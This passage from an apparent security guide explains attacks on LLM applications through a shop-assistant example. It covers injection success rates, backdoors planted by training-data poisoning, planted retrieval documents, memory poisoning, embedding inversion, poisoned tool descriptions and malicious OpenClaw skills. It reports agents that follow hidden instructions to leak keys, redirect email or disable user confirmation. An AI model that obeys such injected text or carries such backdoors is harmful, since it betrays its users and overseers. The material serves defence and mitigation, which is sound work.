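### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If attempts are independent, as assumed in the earlier example of a malicious email that works one time in 200, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attacker needs only 35 attempts for better than even odds. If a stronger model cuts the rate to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 18%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to roughly 87%.

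Real attempts are not independent. A 2% average success rate could mean that every attack works one time in 50, or that 2% of attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a failed attack never works. Most systems fall somewhere between the two.

In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate, and at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The gap suggests that some attacks in the test were easy and others almost never worked.

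Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, through injections and other methods. It reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Of these attempts, 2.8% worked, and only 1,179 people ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the average success rate is still a poor guide to what an expert can do.

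Dependence between attempts can also work against the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, and one who finds a working email can send it to every shop that uses the same assistant. But a defender who notices the failures can stop the attempts by blocking the sender. The calculation that assumes independent attempts is therefore a rough guide, useful mainly as a warning against treating 2% as safe.

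### The latest published rates

OpenAI published newer figures on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Gray Swan released results from its own tests in December. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's rates for several models. The table converts all the results to the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the attacker succeeded.

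| Model | Tester and date | What the figure measures | Attacker succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, August 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
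| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Within 15 attacks | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows don't form a ranking. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% isn't directly comparable with Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, because Argon's figure is for an attacker who gets 15 attacks, and the two companies used different attacks and tasks. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and Gray Swan found Anthropic's current models close behind Google's. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

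Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed more often than not on a graphical interface, even with safeguards. A shop choosing a model could not use the coding result to judge how it would handle an image, such as a photo of a kettle.

Nemotron, the model with the 94.3% figure, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Open-weight models generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests. An organisation that hosts its own model to keep data private may therefore need much stronger controls around it.

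Models with good scores can still be attacked successfully. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Contain it or prevent it?

OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both advise developers to plan for successful prompt injections and limit the damage. OWASP considers this the most effective approach, according to Infosecurity Magazine. David C, writing for the NCSC, warns against any product that claims to "stop" injection and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

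David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most applications, and David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if developers don't design for prompt injection.

The best argument for putting more effort into prevention is that it has recently worked better than many people expected. OpenAI says its latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant, built with the agent software OpenClaw, to try to extract a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt included instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands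 because of an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, thinks the labs' training is making these attacks much harder.

The 6,000 attempts weren't independent. If they had been, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. A secret worth millions might also attract better attackers than a public challenge does. Still, a defence that makes an attacker send thousands of emails gives the shop time to notice. Here, the volume of messages led Google to suspend the email account.

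The effects of prevention and containment also multiply. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 hostile emails a month, 3% succeed, and each success pays out £300. The shop loses £9,000. A check in the payment code that limits refunds to the £30 price of the kettle cuts the loss to £900, and a model that is ten times harder to fool then cuts it further to £90. The shop should write the check first, because it controls its own code and the saving doesn't depend on how clever the next attacker is.

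Limiting what a model can do gives little protection in some applications. If a recruiter's model only scores CVs, an instruction hidden in a CV can do harm by raising its score, without the model calling any tools. Scoring each CV in isolation protects the other candidates' scores, but not the score of the CV that contains the instruction. For that CV, the recruiter has to rely on a model that is hard to fool or have a person read it.

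## How are training data, document stores and memory attacked?

A prompt injection in a customer's email usually affects only the conversation where the model reads it. Text that an attacker gets into a model's training data, a document store or an assistant's memory can affect many conversations, long after the attack. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into a large model's training data, while changing the shop's help articles normally takes a staff login. An assistant can save notes to its memory from anything it reads, including a stranger's email.

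### Poisoned training data

Model producers train LLMs on huge amounts of text from the public web, so an attacker can publish pages and wait for a producer to collect them. The usual aim of this attack, called data poisoning, is to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

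*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested how much training data an attacker needs to control. Researchers had assumed it was a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

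At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor only made the models write gibberish after the trigger, which is a nuisance but would not make an application issue a refund. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They also taught an existing model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

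Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths appear naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to insert the trigger. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on only 10.5%.

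The figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. They did not try the file-path trigger with so few documents, so nobody knows how many it needs. With that trigger, the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest agent and more often on larger ones, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than any of these.

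An attacker may be able to alter half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

Provenance checks help trace a reported attack and let a producer favour trusted sources. However, favouring those sources makes the training data less varied, and it fails when an attacker edits a trusted site. Filtering is even harder. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' tests was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix that described the command as routine. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all such documents would probably discard a lot of legitimate technical writing. Testing the finished model for general ability doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones. Hu and colleagues consider it more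 practical to check an agent's commands before they run. That works whatever the trigger is, but it slows the agent down if a person has to approve the risky ones.

The shop controls only the fine-tuning stage of training. If it fine-tunes a model on old support emails, its customers have written part of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. A large archive of honest emails therefore offers little protection. The shop would be safer with a small set of examples that staff have read, although the model would see fewer kinds of complaint.

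### How a planted document gets retrieved

Most companies are at greater risk from attacks on their own document stores, where a single text can be enough for an attack to work. To see why, suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about refunds and the second for how much it is about waiting times. (One of OpenAI's embedding models uses 1,536 numbers, and none of them has such a simple meaning.) A customer asks how long a refund takes, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). A common way to score similarity is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The shop's refund article has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), so it scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94.

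| Text in the store | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 |
| Refund article | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Delivery times article | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |

If the application retrieves the two best matches, the model reads both the planted text and the genuine refund article. The planted text ranks first because the attacker began it with the question that customers ask, which makes its embedding more similar to the embeddings of their questions. The attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask but doesn't need to know what else is in the store.

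The rest of the planted text has to make the model base its answer on that text instead of the genuine article. It might say that customers must now confirm their card details by phone, give the attacker's number, and describe older instructions as out of date. Because it contains no command to the model, a filter that looks for prompt injections may not flag it.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first systematic attack of this kind. It succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per question in a database of millions. But Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that the systems in such tests often retrieved only five texts, so the planted ones could be the only ones the model received.

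Korn tested four systems, all built on GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions, planting one text per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each system, the table counts only the questions it answered correctly without any planted text.

| System | How it uses the documents | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | Reads the ten best matches once | 81.9% |
| Debate | Gives each of ten passages to a separate model, and the models argue | 45.5% |
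| Agent | Searches as often as it likes before answering | 43.8% |
| Recursive | Writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 24.4% |

The simple pipeline is also the cheapest, and the shop's assistant uses it. The recursive system did best, but it reads far more text per question. Korn can't tell whether its advantage comes from comparing sources carefully or from having more accurate passages to outweigh the false one. The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

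Korn also planted plainly written false passages with no tricks to improve their ranking or discredit other sources. These still fooled the simple pipeline on 30.7% of questions. An outdated help article could mislead customers in much the same way, without any attacker.

### What protects a document store

Many applications split documents into chunks before computing embeddings. They also add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these two steps cut PoisonedRAG's success on one set of questions from 88% to 13% when GPT-4o wrote the answers. The chunking had split the planted texts, and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question directly. Nie and colleagues then wrote planted texts in which every chunk made sense by itself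 and gave the false answer, which raised success to 92%. Four published defences reduced it only to between 69% and 84%.

As with prompt injection, the old attacks had made the system look much safer than it was. Defences can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured these by comparing answers to the same questions with and without each defence. One defence, TrustRAG, groups similar passages to find suspicious ones and then tries to resolve contradictions. In a test with 100 questions and one planted text for each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and found that many of the new mentions rejected the false claim. They confirmed that the defence had worked in 16 cases and had made the model adopt the attacker's answer in 6.

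TrustRAG was still useful in that test. A much simpler defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%. The tests used a small model from 2024, so a newer one might respond better, but a team should measure the effect of such an instruction before relying on it.

Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual similarity scores among the retrieved texts. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, but none when all five were, presumably because no score stood out from the others.

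The shop has a better option because few people need to write its help articles. It can have someone review each change, as in NCSC-IE's chatbot scenario, keep old versions, and let the assistant answer refund questions only from articles marked as official policy. This takes some staff time and delays corrections. An application that searches the open web or documents uploaded by customers can't control its sources this way, so it has to rely more on comparing them and limiting the harm a wrong answer can cause.

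### Memory that outlasts the attack

An assistant with a memory saves notes, such as the user's preferences. In later conversations, the application selects notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context window. A note may have come from a stranger's email, but the model can easily mistake it for something the user said.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice too.

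Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In 15% to 46% of test runs, depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. After another model tuned the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

The differences came largely from what each system returned to the agent. Graphiti nearly always stored the untuned text in some form, but its searches returned short extracted facts, and the hostile content came up in only a third of later sessions. A-MEM, which searches whole session notes, returned it in 90%. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 old, harmless conversations into memory, the attack stopped working on Letta and succeeded less often on the other systems. A new user's assistant may therefore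 be easier to poison than one with a long history.

A planted memory can be hard to notice because it may have no effect for weeks. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false claims about the user in documents such as news articles and legal filings. When the claims were meant to change an agent's later actions, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.) Agents retrieved stored claims for at least 94% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. When they retrieved a claim during a related task, they acted on it 60% to 89% of the time.

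Instructions in the system prompt protect some models more than others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to find instructions that discouraged models from storing claims from documents. For false claims about preferences and beliefs, these instructions cut GPT-5.5's storage rate from 99.8% to 1.2%, but attacks rewritten to get around them raised it to 15.2%. On Kimi-K2.6, the rewritten attacks raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

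A rule in code that stops the application from saving notes from any session in which the agent has read outside text would be firmer. But an email assistant reads outside text in nearly every session, so it would save almost no notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this conflict more generally: saving and retrieving notes freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. A reasonable compromise is to record where each note came from and ask the user before saving one that affects payments or recipients, though frequent questions will annoy users. Removing duplicate notes takes little effort, but it mainly stops crude attacks, such as one mentioned in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that had to store the same text hundreds of times.

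Cleaning up is also difficult, because an agent that acts on a planted note may write new notes about what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests of tuned attacks on A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one of these later notes. Deleting the original note would have left them in place. Restoring the memory from a copy made before the attack is more reliable, but the user loses everything the agent has learned since.

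### Training text that a model can repeat

Data can also leak from all three stores, which OWASP covers in its entry on sensitive information disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these leaks typically happen when users accidentally enter personal data, financial details or passwords and the application later reveals them.

If that text goes into training, the model may memorise it, meaning that its weights contain enough information to reproduce the passage. Researchers commonly test for this by giving a model the start of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a capable model can repeat any text already in its prompt, so researchers have to rule out simple copying. A fair test includes similar passages the model never trained on.

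Models memorise only some of their training data. Earlier studies summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears repeatedly. Safeguards in commercial products don't fully prevent people from extracting memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted varying amounts of copyrighted text from four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). A customer's email should be harder to extract than a popular book, because the book probably appears many times in the training data and the email may appear only once. However, researchers have also extracted rare and sensitive passages.

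A team can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and personal details before training. Automatic tools will miss some details and remove others that the model needed. Deletion after training is hard because erasing an email from the training files doesn't change the weights the model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain without the email, which may be affordable for a small fine-tuned model but rarely is for a large one trained from scratch.

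A model fine-tuned on every customer's emails also has no built-in way to use Anna's emails only when Anna is asking. The shop should therefore use retrieval for facts about particular people, because it can then delete a record or restrict who sees it.

### Embeddings that turn back into text

An attacker who copies a vector store can often work out what the original texts said from their embeddings, using a method called embedding inversion. Some companies mistakenly treat embeddings as anonymous because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. In vec2text, the best-known version of the attack, one model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. These steps repeat until the guess stops improving.

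A 2023 paper reported that vec2text could recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings in its most favourable test. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted the method to newer commercial models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters. The health requests often used stock phrases, which may have made them easier to recover. All the texts had only 60 to 80 characters, so the results give little evidence about whole medical records and are more relevant to a store of short customer questions.

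Training the attack's two models for OpenAI's embeddings took only about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The attacker also had to know which embedding model the victim used and be able to send texts to it, as any paying customer can. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need separate training for each embedding model. On emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information in over 80% of cases. All the reconstruction methods compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A company that runs a private embedding model is therefore harder to attack, but it has to maintain the model itself.

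Adding random noise to the embeddings makes vec2text less effective, but enough noise also makes searches less accurate because it moves the embeddings of similar texts apart. It is simpler to protect the vector store as carefully as the original documents, with encryption and restricted access. When a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the shop should also delete the embeddings and any chunks and backup copies.

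### Retrieval that ignores permissions

An attacker may be able to get other people's documents by asking the application for them. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) attributes this to retrieval systems ranking documents by relevance, not by whether the user may read them. One company's confidential file can therefore appear in another company's results because it best matches the question.

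Permission-aware retrieval attaches an access label to each document and searches only the documents that the user may see. If the application instead picks the five best matches first and then removes forbidden ones, the user may be left with nothing even though the store contains an answer the user may see. The application must also check permissions before the model reads the text.

Arceo and Narsing found that such checks eliminated leaks between customers and added negligible delay. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites another test in which database rules cut leakage from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. At 0.2%, a service that answered 10,000 queries a day would leak data in about 20 of its answers. The zero result is convincing because the database applies the same rule to every query.

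The main difficulty is keeping the labels accurate. Someone has to update them when an employee changes jobs or a document moves, and a wrong label can expose a file to everyone in a group. Some products instead use a model to classify passages as confidential. The survey cites one such filter that caught only about 74% of the material it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. A model may be useful for finding documents that lack a label, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

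Separate indexes for each customer offer stronger protection against a faulty filter, because a search of one index can't return another customer's files. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists them among the common methods, along with access labels and gateways that check permissions outside the vector store. Separate indexes need more storage and administration, especially if the company has to copy shared documents into each one. They make sense for a supplier with 50 business customers. The shop, with thousands of individual customers, would do better to keep their records in its ordinary database and look them up by verified account.

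An application can leak data even when its permissions are correct, if it checks the sender's permissions but not the recipient's. Suppose an employee who can read every order asks an assistant to draft a reply to Anna, a customer. The assistant can retrieve another customer's order and mention it in the email. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) discusses email assistants of this kind and calls for strict, deterministic access control. In this example, the application should retrieve only what both Anna and the employee are allowed to see. The assistant then sometimes won't have a useful internal note, and the employee will have to look it up and decide whether to share it.

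## How are plugins and other tools attacked?

Hostile text in an email, a help article or a stored memory can change what a model writes, but the application needs a tool to pay a refund, send a file or delete a record. Attackers can manipulate the model that calls the tool or tamper with the tool itself.

### What happens in a tool call

The context window already holds a description of each tool, including its name and purpose. The description also includes a schema, which defines the values the tool accepts, according to *Tools* (2026), part of the widely used Model Context Protocol standard. The shop's refund tool might accept an order number, an amount and a card. The model uses the description to decide whether the tool suits the task, then writes the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each field.

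Ordinary code then checks the arguments against the schema. This would catch an amount written as "lots" but not a £300 refund for a £30 kettle, because 300 is a valid number. The code then runs the tool, which logs in to the payment system. The login may belong to the shop, to the person using the assistant or to the company that supplied the tool. The payment system identifies the request only by that login, so it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted it. The tool's result goes back into the context window, where the model may respond with another call.

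### From chatbot plugins to a common standard

In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT users add plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' services. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) reports that the plugins already had a data-theft problem by May 2023. These plugins worked only with ChatGPT. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets developers write a tool once and connect it to many AI applications. The other major model providers have since adopted it.

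An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the application that uses them is the host. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that a local server runs on the user's own computer under the user's identity, so it can read any file the user can. A remote server runs on the internet. MCP doesn't require remote servers to use OAuth, a common way for users to let one service act for them on another without sharing a password.

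Agent skills are a newer kind of plugin, introduced by Anthropic in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts for it to run. Users usually install a skill by copying its folder, and the scripts run with the user's privileges.

### When a legitimate tool serves the wrong person

An attacker can exploit a tool even when it works as designed. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore write a bug report that made an agent copy private code to a public page, using only normal calls to the tool.

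An attacker can sometimes misuse a tool without fooling the model, because the tool has more permissions than the person using it. Suppose a shop gives its trainees an assistant whose order search logs in to the database with an administrator's account. A trainee who should see only this week's orders can ask for any customer's history and get it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to run each action with the user's own permissions. The database would then reject the trainee's request, however the model phrased it.

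One way to do this is to forward the user's access token, a digital pass that a login service issues for a particular service. However, the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services. If the order server accepted any valid token, a thief with one for the shop's newsletter system might use it to read orders, and the request could be logged under the wrong party's name.

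The same guidance describes how an attacker can get a pass by getting around the consent page. Some MCP servers connect many applications to an outside service, such as a calendar, under a single shared identity. When a user first approves access, the calendar service stores a cookie in their browser so it doesn't have to ask for consent again. An attacker registers their own application with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the calendar service recognises the cookie and the shared identity and skips the consent page, and the MCP server sends the login code to the attacker. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each application separately.

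### Descriptions that give orders

The model reads tool descriptions in the same context window as its other input, so a malicious supplier can hide instructions in them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called this tool poisoning and demonstrated it with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and put their contents in an extra argument. The coding assistant Cursor followed them. It asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the stolen login key.

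A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. In one test, Invariant Labs connected an agent to a malicious tool for adding numbers and a trusted email tool from a different server. The adding tool's description included a false rule about how to send email. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and the only visible call was to the trusted tool.

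A supplier can also offer an accurate description and change it after the user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the host stores a hash of the approved description and checks it before each use. Pinning takes little computation and catches any rewording. But a remote server's owner can change the code without changing the description, and the hash would still match. Running a local copy of the server avoids this if the user pins the code too, though someone then has to review and install each security update.

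### Malicious packages and the OpenClaw agent

Attackers can also publish a harmful package and wait for people to install it. In early 2026 they did this on a large scale to users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. According to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), OpenClaw launched in November 2025 and had more than 145,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, by early February. It stored passwords unencrypted, and nobody vetted its plugins.

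By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Many had names like those of popular skills, and the attackers had inflated their download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

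MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, tracing four attacks that researchers had found or demonstrated over the previous two weeks:

- **Exposed controls.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. They could read the passwords for connected services and, through the chat window, take full control of the container in which the agent ran.
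- **A poisoned skill.** Researchers hid a prompt in a skill that could run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- **One click.** A link to a malicious page changed the agent's settings, turned off user confirmation and ran commands outside the agent's protected environment.
- **Remote control.** A web page with an injection made the agent run a script, which added lasting instructions to its future system prompts. The attacker could then send it new commands from a distance.

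MITRE identified seven techniques new to its ATLAS database. The most common techniques across the cases were prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to the agent's settings. MITRE listed the mitigations for changes to settings and escapes to the host computer as still under investigation. The one-click case suggests storing the settings that control confirmation and isolation somewhere the agent can't write to. This is less convenient because users can no longer ask the agent to reconfigure itself.

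### How common are unsafe tools?

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. An automated scanner searched the source code of 14,353 of them for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 of the warnings by hand and found that only 56% were real. After correcting for the error rate of each type of warning, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness, usually that they accepted connections without a login or from too many places. One person did all the checking, and a suspicious line of code doesn't prove that anyone can exploit it.

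Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions. But *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Hasan and co-authors found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Differences in the scanners may explain much of the gap. Kraishan's looked for openly worded instructions and would miss disguised ones. It also recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so its result is weaker evidence than the full sample suggests. Still, openly worded poisoning of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated seems rare in the registry.

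Changes after approval are a more immediate concern. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had altered a description or destination without changing the identifiers that users see. These included 370 that had moved to a different internet host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so the user's software has to keep its own copies to detect changes in them.

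In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills as well as scanning for them. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026, picked out 4,287 that matched suspicious patterns, and ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed the skills that misbehaved and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of those collected. The true number may be higher, because they didn't run the other 94,093. A single attacker had published more than half of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157.

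A skill can be dangerous without being malicious. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the files of 6,309 skills and work out what each skill could do. About half could run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. A skill can include a list of tools that the agent may use without asking. The list looks like a set of permissions, but it doesn't block other tools. Only 770 of the skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

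### Excessive agency

An injection can do only as much damage as the tools allow. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency lists three causes of this design flaw, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the same three for the 2026 edition. The remedy for each cause is shown here for the refund tool.

| Cause | In the refund tool | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | The shop installs a general payment tool that can also issue vouchers and change customers' bank details | Offer the model a single function that refunds an order |
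| Too many permissions | The tool's login can send any amount to any card | Use a login that can pay only the original card, up to the price of the order |
| Too much autonomy | The tool pays every refund immediately | Hold refunds above £100 until a member of staff approves them |

The remedies work best together. Removing the voucher function stops the model from calling it, but a bug in the remaining code might still allow access to the payment system's other features. Restricting the login's permissions would block that. Approval covers cases that are within the permissions but costly, such as when a customer falsely reports a genuine £900 order as broken.

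OWASP also recommends avoiding open-ended tools. A tool that lets the model write its own database commands to look up orders could also delete them, unless the database login forbids it. A function that takes an order number and returns one record is safer, but developers then have to build a separate function for each kind of question, and those functions can't answer questions nobody planned for.

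A limit on the number of refunds caps the loss from an attack but doesn't prevent one. With a maximum of 20 refunds an hour at £30 each, a fraudster could take at most £600 an hour before someone noticed. Even with every remedy in place, a customer can falsely claim that a kettle is cracked and get £30 back, as they could from a human agent.

These limits also protect against the model's own mistakes. If a model misreads "order 1187" as "order 1178", it will try to refund the wrong person, but a login restricted to the sender's own orders blocks the refund.

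### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker needs three things to steal data through an agent, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content that the attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The attacker's content supplies the malicious instruction, and the private data is what the attacker wants to steal. Without a way to send data out, the model may still follow the instruction and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

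The support assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, searches order records and sends replies. The shop has to read and answer emails, but it can limit the order search to the verified sender's own orders, so that a reply contains only what that customer may already see. For an assistant that summarises the whole inbox for a manager, it makes more sense to remove the ability to send data out, because the manager needs to see everyone's data but the assistant doesn't need to write to anyone.

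Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which stolen data leaves. Finding every route is hard because any tool that can fetch a web page can send stolen data in the address it requests. Combining tools makes this even harder. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes an attack that researchers built from a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The calendar server alone could not have sent the data anywhere. The project concludes that the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one tool.

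Once the model has read outside text, the application can therefore apply the rule by blocking any tool that could send data out, or by asking a person before using one. An agent can still read the web in one session and handle private files in another. This separation fails if the agent's memory carries hostile notes or private facts between the sessions, so the memory needs to be separated too.

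Removing one part of the trifecta prevents data theft but not other kinds of harm. A fraudster can get a refund from an agent that has no access to private data, and an injection can make an agent delete files even if the agent can't send data out.

### Do people notice what they approve?

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but people who see the same question all day may stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading the requests, because most of them were probably harmless.

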